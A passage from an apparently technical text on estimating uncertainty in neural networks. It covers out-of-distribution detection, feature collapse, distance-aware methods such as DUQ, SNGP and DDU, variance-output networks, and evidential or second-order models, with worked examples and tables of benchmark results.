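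The proof shows that misleading coordinates exist. It doesn't show that pixels are an example, though pixel values do reflect somewhat arbitrary choices about camera sensors, image processing and resolution. The formula does not apply directly to text, which is discrete, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that dividing text into tokens involves similar choices. For example, treating "color" and "colour" as one token gives that token a higher probability than either spelling would have alone.

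One solution is to divide the density of familiar data by a background density. A change of coordinates scales both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But to choose the background, someone must specify what unfamiliar inputs are like. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking by density alone gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. An even spread in one coordinate system is generally uneven in another, so using density alone amounts to assuming a particular background.

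*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a wrong assumption can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The best score is the input x itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. Scoring by the exact density of the familiar inputs gives only 0.86, because −2 then counts as just as suspicious as 2.

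The objection is weaker against the formula of Williams and colleagues, in which epistemic uncertainty depends on N p(x) V(x), roughly the number of training points that the model averages over. A change of coordinates that halves the density around x doubles the volume of the averaging region, so the product stays the same. The model determines this region by which inputs it treats as similar to x.

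### Data near lower-dimensional surfaces

The calculations for 100 independent coordinates may also overstate the problem for real data. Photographs of a rigid object turning on a fixed axis have thousands of pixels, but a single angle determines all their values, so the photographs lie along a curve. In the extreme case where all 100 coordinates are copies of one number, the squared distance between two inputs is 100 times the squared difference between their numbers, so distances are no more alike than they would be with one coordinate. Many researchers think that natural images and similar data lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the raw input.

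Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use this idea to analyse an outside measure of reliability called the trust score. The method first discards the training points of each class that lie in the sparsest regions. The score for a new input is then

(distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

If a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and the nearest example of a cat is at distance 2 while the nearest example of another class is at distance 6, the score is 6/2 = 3. A score below 1 means that another class is closer, which suggests that the label is wrong.

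The bounds limit the method's error in finding the dense region of each class. They depend on D when the data fill all D dimensions of the input, but on d when the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension d, even if some of the data are noise spread over all D dimensions. The method does not need to know d or find the surface.

This is a large improvement, but the guarantee can still be weak. When d is large, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2d)). For a 10-dimensional surface, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data, though the actual error may be much smaller. Under the theorem's assumptions, a high score shows only that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which can itself be wrong on noisy inputs.

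On five datasets with relatively few dimensions, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence. On images it offered little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. They measured distances between images using the networks' internal activations, not pixels. They say that the choice of space matters and that later layers generally work better, although they saw little difference between the layers they tried on the image datasets.

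Later experiments show a stronger dependence on the space. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of density model to the features of three networks that had learned from images without labels. The average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar photographs was 0.64 with MAE, 0.87 with DINO and 0.93 with DINOv2. All three networks turned each photograph into 768 numbers, so the difference came from what the features represented rather than their number.

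Some measures of nearness work poorly even when they are applied to a classifier's features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues tested a standard density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each training point, on features from classifiers trained on three image collections. Its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.61. A nearest-neighbour method scored 0.80 to 0.93 with features from the same classifiers.

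### Which dimensions to ignore

In the example with 100 coordinates, ignoring 99 of them solved the problem, but this required knowing which one mattered. Li and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps with real features. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and detected unfamiliar images using a distance that accounts for how much the features vary in each direction. Restricting this distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

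They could find those directions only by using the unfamiliar images themselves, and the directions did not carry over to other sets of unfamiliar images. With one classifier, the 32 directions selected for one set of unfamiliar photographs made it harder to detect two other sets, one of textures and one of plants and animals.

Which dimensions are relevant depends on the task. Background colour is irrelevant to naming an animal but essential to judging whether a photograph was taken at sea. Nobody can list a photograph's relevant dimensions in advance, so the network has to learn them from its training data, and training rewards only distinctions that help with the training task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The distance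 measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

A dimension can also seem irrelevant because it never varied in training. In the earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the only training input was (1, 0), so the data contained no information about w₂. If an engineer drops x₂ for that reason, the new input (1, 5) looks identical to the training input, and the variance due to ignorance appears to be 0.038. With x₂ included, the variance is 25.04, almost all of it due to uncertainty about w₂.

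## Training features in which distance from the data has meaning

A trained classifier has already learned which dimensions to ignore for its task. The layers before the output turn a photograph into a list of features, a few hundred numbers in a typical image network, and training adjusts those layers until the classes are easy to separate. Two photographs of the same cat, one shifted slightly to the left, differ in thousands of pixels but can have nearly the same features. Distances between features therefore leave out much of the variation that dominates distances between pixels. They also take little extra computation, because a single run of the network gives both the prediction and the features.

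The difficulty is that training may also discard whatever would have marked an input as unfamiliar.

### Feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random flips. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so a network loses no accuracy if its only feature is x₁.

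The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) both have a feature value of 1, although the second is 1,000 standard deviations from anything in the training data. Any distance, density or variance computed from the features is therefore the same for both. Mapping unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones is called feature collapse.

Whether the collapse matters depends on what x₂ measures. If x₂ is a patient's blood test result, a doctor would want to know about a value of 1000, but if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so a method that preserves x₂ relies on an assumption that can't be tested with that data.

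Late in ordinary classifier training, the features of each class draw together until the variation within the class almost vanishes, a pattern known as neural collapse (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, 2026). It is especially severe when all the training images come from one narrow domain. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tested an extra loss that pulls each training point towards the centre of its class. The extra loss made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, even though tighter clusters leave more empty space for those inputs to fall into.

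The usual output layer causes a further problem. It computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, so its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, and an input far beyond all the training cats can receive more confidence than a typical cat. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) therefore set two conditions. The output layer must respond to distance from the training data, and the features h(x) must preserve distances between inputs:

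L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′), with L₁ > 0.

Here d is the distance between two inputs, and the bars denote the distance between their features. The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The feature x₁ violates the lower bound because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart but have the same feature value.

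### DUQ: distance to class centres

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification or DUQ, gives each class c a centre e_c and a weight matrix W_c. For an input with features f(x), it computes a closeness to each centre,

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²),

where n is the number of coordinates of the centre and σ is a fixed length. The network predicts the class with the highest K_c, and that highest value serves as its confidence. With σ = 0.1, the value used on CIFAR-10, an input that differs from the nearest centre by 0.05 per coordinate has a closeness of 0.88, while one that differs by 0.3 has a closeness of 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the closeness values need not sum to one. A photograph of a bird can therefore be far from both "cat" and "dog".

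Training treats each K_c as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The loss raises the closeness to the correct centre and lowers it for the others, while each centre follows a running average of its own class's features. To discourage collapse, the method adds a gradient penalty:

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ lists how fast the summed closeness changes with each number in the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, meaning it applies to gradients that are too small as well as too large. A one-sided penalty on large gradients would allow a constant function, which ignores the input. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, only the two-sided version made the network uncertain everywhere away from the data.

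Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain this success. The penalty controls the gradient's length but does not constrain directions at right angles to it. In the example with two inputs, the function x₁ has a gradient of (1, 0), whose length is 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores x₂.

DUQ, trained on CIFAR-10, separated new CIFAR-10 photographs from the house numbers in SVHN with an AUROC of 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it. An ordinary classifier scored 0.906, and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. The penalty reduced DUQ's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, a weak penalty raised AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and strong penalties lowered it to about 0.93.

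One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds with the penalty, compared with 21 seconds for an ordinary classifier, so training took about as long as training five networks. Once trained, DUQ was only 25% slower than one ordinary network.

DUQ has been hard to extend to more classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it did not reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces the penalty with a network whose structure enforces both distance bounds.

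### SNGP: spectral normalization and a Gaussian process

Liu and colleagues control distances layer by layer. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Spectral normalization estimates this norm after each training step and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, scales W down so that its norm equals c.

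By itself, this only limits stretching, and a matrix of zeros would satisfy it. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which many modern networks use. A residual block adds its input to the result of its calculation:

h(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose g changes by at most α times the distance between its inputs, with α below 1. Then g can cancel at most a fraction α of that distance. To erase x₂ in the earlier example, g would have to subtract all of x₂, which requires α = 1. With α = 0.9, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are still at least 100 apart after one block.

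Over m blocks, L₁ is (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ is (1 + α)ᵐ. The table gives these bounds for 10 blocks.

| α | Smallest share of a distance that can remain | Largest possible stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 times |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 times |

The guarantee can therefore be extremely weak in a deep network. If α is 1 or more, there is no positive lower bound. Engineers often choose c above 1 because other parts of the network rescale the activations.

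The lower bound also cannot hold for every possible input if there are fewer features than input dimensions, because any continuous function must then give some different inputs the same features. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, while the wide network that Liu and colleagues used ends in 640 features. The bound can still hold for inputs on a surface with few enough dimensions. Familiar photographs may lie near such a surface, but unfamiliar inputs need not.

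The second part of the method, called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process or SNGP, is a new output layer. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions defined by a prior covariance, like exp(−d²/2ℓ²) in the thermometer models. Exact calculation would be slow with many training points, so SNGP approximates it with D random waves:

Φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b).

The numbers in this W and b are random and stay fixed, and training sets a weight for each wave and class. The score for a class is the weighted sum of the waves, and its variance is

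ΦᵀΣΦ, where Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training points, and pᵢ is the network's probability for the class at point i. This is another precision matrix, with one term from the prior and one from each point. If n training points share the input's features and the rest are far away, the variance is about 1/(1 + np(1 − p)). For 100 such points it is 0.04 when p is 0.5 but 0.50 when p is 0.99, so the variance depends on the predictions as well as the number of neighbours. The variance is about 1 when no training points are nearby.

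The scores fall towards zero far from the data, which makes the class probabilities nearly equal. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are the best choice for unfamiliar inputs if one must guard against the least favourable true labels. In the longer account of the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note that this can be too cautious. A pickup truck may be unlike the ordinary trucks a network was trained on, but "truck" is still a sensible guess.

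SNGP trains the features and output weights together, under spectral normalization. It computes the matrix Σ from a formula during the last pass through the training data, so no loss trains the variance to be accurate. But the finished network's output probabilities include this variance, so SNGP is close to a network trained to report its own uncertainty.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection for which 1 is perfect. The table also gives calibration error and the time per photograph. The models in the two middle rows each use only one part of the method.

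| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | ECE | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.023 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.025 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.029 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.018 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.010 | 38.1 |

Either part alone greatly improved detection of house numbers, but only the combination also improved calibration. The ensemble was still better calibrated than the combination, but it took about six times as long to run.

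### DDU: a density fitted after training

If spectral normalization is what makes the features useful, a special output layer may be unnecessary. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested this idea by training an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, they ran the training data through the network once and fitted a bell-shaped density to the features of each class, using the class's mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The density of a new input's features z is

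q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of training points in class c and N is the normal density. A low q(z) indicates high epistemic uncertainty. For inputs with a high density, the entropy of the softmax probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) falls between training a network to report its uncertainty and analyzing the network from outside. Training shapes the features, but no training loss involves the density fitted to them. An engineer could fit a different density to the same network without changing its predictions.

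Keeping the two measures separate matters because each fails to detect one kind of uncertainty. Softmax entropy can be low for an unfamiliar input, as it was for each network given the bent coin. Density does not distinguish a clear handwritten 3 from one that could equally be an 8, if both kinds are common in the training data. DUQ also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because an ambiguous digit between two centres can appear far from both.

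Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation by using uncertainty scores to choose which images to label from 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing images with low feature density, as DDU does, led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy wasted labels on ambiguous digits, and accuracy never exceeded about 50%.

They also compared how well the methods detect unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC averaged over 25 runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

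| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy of an ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble while using only one network. DUQ did worse than ordinary softmax entropy on all three collections, and SNGP did no better than softmax entropy on house numbers, so the advantages reported in their original papers depended partly on the set-up and the baseline.

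Spectral normalization explains only part of DDU's success. Without it, the same density score still reached 0.961 on house numbers. After training on CIFAR-100, adding spectral normalization left the score at 0.875 for house numbers but raised it from 0.781 to 0.831 for Tiny-ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections alone make features sensitive to changes in the input. They limited the spectral norm to 3, which is far too high for the bound on residual blocks to apply, so the improvement is an experimental result without a theoretical guarantee.

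Fitting the density can also be difficult. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, fewer than the wide network's 640 features, so the estimated covariance has zero variance in some directions and the density is undefined without a small correction. In the original experiments, DDU's AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63 on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers, though later runs exceeded 0.7. Ordinary softmax entropy scored about 0.51.

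### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar photographs is different from predicting errors. A classifier may correctly label a truck in heavy rain that looks unlike any training photograph, and it may mistake a typical cat for a dog. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and DDU among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little computation, but that rating does not cover how well they predict errors.

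In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this second ability as conditions gradually changed. They corrupted CIFAR photographs with blur, noise and other distortions at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, then lowered the sun and added rain. The table gives the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones.

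| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not train | did not train |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU's density was much worse than the entropy of an ordinary network, and in the driving scenes it was slightly worse than chance. SNGP clearly beat softmax entropy on the corrupted photographs and tied with it in the simulator. Postels and colleagues attribute the difference to SNGP using the predicted class probabilities, which DDU's density ignores. Features contain information about the scene that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

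The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU because it tests the feature density alone. Mukhoti and colleagues intended the density to indicate when to trust the softmax entropy, so an engineer would use both. But the results are strong evidence against using feature density as a general measure of how likely a network is to be wrong.

More recently, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) also found on ImageNet that the two tasks favour different methods. An ordinary network's own uncertainty was hard to beat for deciding which predictions to reject, but ensembles and several other methods were clearly better at detecting very unfamiliar images. PostNet, which turns feature density into counts for a second-order distribution, was among the weakest at both.

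### How much of the input to preserve

In the same study of changing conditions, Postels and colleagues tested whether preserving distance more strongly improves these methods. They trained networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularization, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, SNGP and DDU, stronger regularization did not reliably make uncertainty a better guide to errors, which casts doubt on distance preservation as the reason these methods work. Postels and colleagues suspect the cause is that the methods try to preserve Euclidean distance between images, which reflects meaning poorly.

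Preserving distances perfectly would bring back the irrelevant dimensions, which hid the shift in the example with 100 coordinates. Keeping only the coordinate that mattered in that example would miss any change in the other 99. The bound applies the same limits to all differences, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

Another approach is to preserve information about the input rather than a particular distance. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) compared densities fitted to different layers. Each layer can lose information about the input but cannot recover what an earlier layer lost. New inputs were therefore more likely to look unfamiliar under densities from early layers, while densities from deep layers behaved more like ensembles. The researchers then added a loss that rewarded features from which a second network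 could reconstruct the input. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs but made uncertainty less clearly related to errors near the training data.

Reconstruction was also the only kind of regularization that clearly worked better when strengthened in the later rotation test. Even so, its density score predicted errors in the driving scenes less well than softmax entropy did (0.744 against 0.854). *Don't Collapse Your Features* instead combines distances from several layers, so that details discarded by the last layer can still affect the result.

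Spectral normalization may also help by limiting the weights, which can reduce overfitting. It improved the epistemic estimates of four single-network methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), but this alone is not evidence that preserving distances caused the gain.

### Large pretrained networks

Most of these experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch. Engineers usually pretrain large networks on broad data, then adapt them to a task. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP in this setting with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They trained it to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds, then gave it requests that fitted none of them.

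| Method | AUROC for unfamiliar requests | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.941 | 18.9 |
| SNGP | 0.969 | 17.4 |

Calibration error fell from 0.024 to 0.014, close to the 0.013 of a ten-network ensemble that took 84 milliseconds per request. These results are encouraging, but BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and choosing among 150 labels is much simpler than writing an answer.

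The distance bound is also harder to establish for language models. Changing "the drug is safe" to "the drug is unsafe" alters one word and reverses the meaning, so counting edits is a poor measure of distance. Liu and colleagues say that the distance should reflect meaning, but spectral normalization cannot supply such a measure because it only controls distances between the vectors that enter each layer. Self-attention, which these models use to combine information from different words, is another obstacle because it can stretch distances without limit unless the size of its inputs is limited.

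*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google, applies distance-preserving features to large prediction tasks like those in recommendation systems. Its networks use spectral normalization and a Bayesian treatment of the last layer. On three large benchmarks, they matched the predictive performance of ensembles that need much more computation. The paper shows that epistemic uncertainty grows with the square of the distance from the training data, but this result assumes the two-sided bound.

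The same paper describes another way to guarantee the lower bound without that assumption. It appends the raw input x to the features f(x), so two combined vectors are always at least as far apart as their inputs. In the earlier example, (1, 0) and (1, 1000) stay at least 1,000 apart whatever the network learns. But irrelevant input dimensions count toward the distance again, so this method suits a table of 20 meaningful measurements better than a photograph.

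Broad pretraining can also preserve distinctions that training on a narrow task would discard, such as the one between dogs and cats, without any explicit constraint on distance. But it does not guarantee useful distances. The density model that Ding and colleagues tested worked far better on features from DINOv2 than on features from MAE.

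## Adding an output for uncertainty, and what labels can teach it

DUQ, SNGP and DDU derive uncertainty from where an input's features lie. A more direct approach is to give the network a separate output for uncertainty and train it along with the prediction. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, built a network of this kind for predicting a quantity. For each input it outputs a prediction μ and a variance s², and training minimizes

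½ log s² + (y − μ)² / (2s²),

where y is the recorded output. Apart from a constant, this is the logarithmic score for a bell curve with mean μ and variance s².

A larger s² softens the penalty for an error but raises the log term. If the expected squared error at an input is E, the expected loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to s² is zero:

1/(2s²) − E/(2s⁴) = 0, which gives s² = E.

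For example, if E is 4, the expected loss is 1.19 at s² = 4, compared with 2.00 at s² = 1 and 1.51 at s² = 16. The network can therefore learn its expected squared error even though the training data includes no error bars.

E equals the variance of the noise plus the squared gap between μ and the true mean, so s² also reflects errors from a poor fit. Nix and Weigend used this to study predictions of a laser's intensity. The only noise in the recorded values came from rounding, so a large s² mostly showed where the network fitted badly. On new laser data, 63% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 88% within two. A bell curve would have given 68% and 95%, so the error bars were somewhat too narrow.

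### How the variance output fails

The loss also changes how the network learns its predictions. Each training point pulls μ toward y with a force of (y − μ)/s². If s² has already adjusted to match the squared error, this force has size 1/|y − μ|, so a point with an error of 10 pulls a hundredth as hard as a point with an error of 0.1. Under ordinary squared error, it would pull 100 times as hard.

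Giving less weight to points with large errors makes sense if the errors are due to noise. But early in training, most errors are large because the network has not learned much yet. The network can raise s² for points that it could have learned to fit, which leaves them with little influence on training, so the poor fit persists.

Nix and Weigend avoided this by training in three stages. The network first learned μ from half of the data with ordinary squared error. With those weights fixed, it learned s² from its squared errors on the other half, because errors on points it had already fitted could be misleadingly small. Finally, they trained all the weights on the full loss. On a computer-generated curve with uneven noise, the last stage also improved the predictions, lowering the squared error from 0.593 to 0.570 of the outputs' variance, close to the 0.563 of a perfect model.

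The other failure occurs away from the data. The loss is a sum over training points, so it has no term for inputs far from all of them, and s² there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x) for x between 0 and 10. The predictions were almost perfect in that range, but s² was much too small within it and did not rise outside it.

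They attribute part of the underestimate to mini-batches, the small random samples of data used in each training step. A batch may contain only one point from some region. Training can then lower the loss by moving the predicted mean μ towards that point, but a single point gives no information about how much the outputs vary around an unknown mean.

### Repairs to the variance output

One fix multiplies each point's loss by (s²)ᵇ, treating this factor as a constant when calculating the training step. With b = 0, the loss is unchanged. With b = 1, each point influences μ as it would under squared error. With b = ½, all points have about equal influence on μ once s² matches their squared errors. The best s² for an input doesn't depend on b, because the factor scales the whole loss for that input.

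Detlefsen and colleagues made four changes:

- They built mini-batches from neighbouring points, then reweighted the points to correct for the uneven sampling.
- They never updated μ and s² in the same step.
- They replaced the single variance with a distribution over variances, which gives predictions heavier tails when data are scarce.
- They forced the variance towards a fixed value η far from the data.

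With the last change, the network outputs (1 − v)s² + vη, where v rises from 0 to 1 with the distance to the nearest of several learned reference points. High uncertainty away from the data is therefore built into the formula, and the designer has to choose η. The method also needs a space in which distance is meaningful.

In the x·sin(x) test, only the network with all four changes followed the changing noise, avoided underestimating it and reported more uncertainty outside the data. The other methods tested included an ensemble and dropout sampling. On four other regression datasets, the neighbouring batches and heavier tails helped most.

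Noise contrastive priors instead train the network to be uncertain on invented inputs. krasserm (2020), in *Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions*, explains the method with 40 noisy points from two separate stretches of a wavy curve. A Bayesian treatment of one layer gives each prediction a mean m and an epistemic variance v. Without the noise contrastive prior, the network was overconfident in the gap between the stretches.

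The method adds random noise to each training input, here with a standard deviation of 0.2. At the new input, it trains the network towards a bell curve centred on the original output y, with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, the extra loss is

½ log v + (1 + (y − m)²) / (2v).

This extra loss is the Nix and Weigend loss with 1 added to the squared error, as if the training data included widely scattered outputs at the new input. If m equals y, the extra loss is 0.5 at v = 1 but 47.7 at v = 0.01, so it discourages small values of v. Close to real data, the ordinary loss pushes v back down.

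The method assumes that a network trained to be uncertain at the edge of its data will also be uncertain farther out. This is plausible for a curve with one input. It is less clear what noise to add to photographs, since random changes to pixels make a picture of a cat grainy but do not turn it into a picture of a dog.

### Second-order outputs

Second-order methods train a single network to output a distribution over possible probabilities, in order to separate noise from ignorance. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α for each class. Dividing a class's parameter by the total α₀ gives that class's average probability, and a larger α₀ makes the distribution narrower. The parameters behave much like counts of past observations.

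The table gives three examples for a coin. The last column is the epistemic term of the entropy formula, with the average taken over the Dirichlet distribution instead of over an ensemble. A single network with a second-order output can have a nonzero value for this term.

| Parameters (heads, tails) | Average probability of heads | Standard deviation | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.28 bits |
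| 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 bits |
| 300, 100 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.002 bits |

There is no standard way to turn the distribution into one number. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 second-order methods, which between them use the total count, the epistemic entropy term, the variance and the entropy of the second-order distribution itself.

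Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, recommend choosing the uncertainty measure to suit the task. They define epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities. With the logarithmic score as the loss, this is the entropy term in the table, which worked best in their tests for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With the share of wrong answers as the loss, it worked best for choosing which data to label.

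Prior networks, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced in 2018, train on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The target is a narrow Dirichlet distribution around the right class for familiar inputs and a flat one for unfamiliar inputs. The engineer decides how certain the network should be in each case and has to supply the unfamiliar examples. The network might not be uncertain about kinds of unfamiliar input missing from those examples.

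Evidential classification, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced the same year, needs only ordinary labelled data. If Q is the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs, the loss for a training point is

(average over Q of the Brier score) + λ · KL(Q, uniform).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards placing Q near probabilities that predict the label well. The second term, a regularizer, penalizes narrow distributions, and the constant λ sets its strength. A low total count α₀ then indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

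### Evidential regression

Alexander Amini and colleagues extended the idea to predicting quantities in 2020. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over bell curves. The prediction is γ, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

aleatoric = β/(α − 1), epistemic = β/((α − 1)ν).

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so ν corresponds to the number of readings in a square of the thermometer map. The loss is the logarithmic score of the overall prediction plus the regularizer λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which penalizes high counts where the error is large.

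The logarithmic score cannot determine ν, though. The overall prediction averages over the bell curves, and its shape depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 3, the three settings below give the same prediction and therefore the same score on any data.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

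The data can show that the total variance is 1, but how it is divided depends on the regularizer. In this example, whenever the prediction has any error, the regularizer favours the smallest ν and hence the highest epistemic share. Jürgens and colleagues also find it odd that the usual measure treats only ν as a count, since α reflects a number of observations too.

### Why labels do not reveal ignorance

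In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that the problem affects second-order training in general. They illustrate it with a simple case in which every training input is the same and the labels are tosses of one coin.

Suppose the coin lands heads in 3 of 4 tosses. Let Q be a distribution over the probability of heads, with mean m and variance v. The Brier score, averaged over Q and over the tosses, is

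(m − 0.75)² + v + 0.1875.

Any spread in Q adds to the loss, so the best Q puts all its mass on 0.75. The same formula holds for 300 heads in 400 tosses, so the best Q is the same. Yet 4 tosses should leave much more doubt than 400. Bayesian inference from a uniform prior gives a standard deviation of 0.18 after 4 tosses and 0.02 after 400.

Scoring only the mean of Q removes v from the formula, so it no longer rewards false certainty. But every Q with a mean of 0.75 now gets the same score. This includes a single point at 0.75, the Dirichlet distributions (3, 1) and (300, 100), and even a distribution that gives a 75% chance to a coin that always lands heads and a 25% chance to one that never does.

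The regularizer can keep Q from collapsing, but it does not supply the missing information. If the loss is the logarithmic score averaged over Q, plus λ times the divergence from uniform for each toss, the best Q is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

1 + 0.75/λ and 1 + 0.25/λ.

The standard deviation does not depend on the number of tosses. With λ = 1, it is 0.25 after 4 tosses or after a billion. Getting the Bayesian answer requires λ = 1/4 for 4 tosses and λ = 1/400 for 400, so whoever sets λ must already know how much evidence there is, which is what the model is being trained to report. For a network, the right λ would differ from input to input, because some inputs have many relevant training points nearby and others have few.

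Bengs and colleagues prove that Q collapses to a point if λ is too small and stays spread out even with unlimited data if λ is too large. In their simulations, however, Q narrowed as data grew. For a fair coin with λ = 1, its entropy fell from 9.6 bits with 10 tosses to 3.2 bits with 100,000, compared with 9.97 bits for a uniform distribution. This is expected if the penalty applies once to the whole dataset instead of once per toss. Such a penalty works for a coin because every toss gives evidence about the same probability, but a network's training points are about many different inputs.

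### What the theorem rules out

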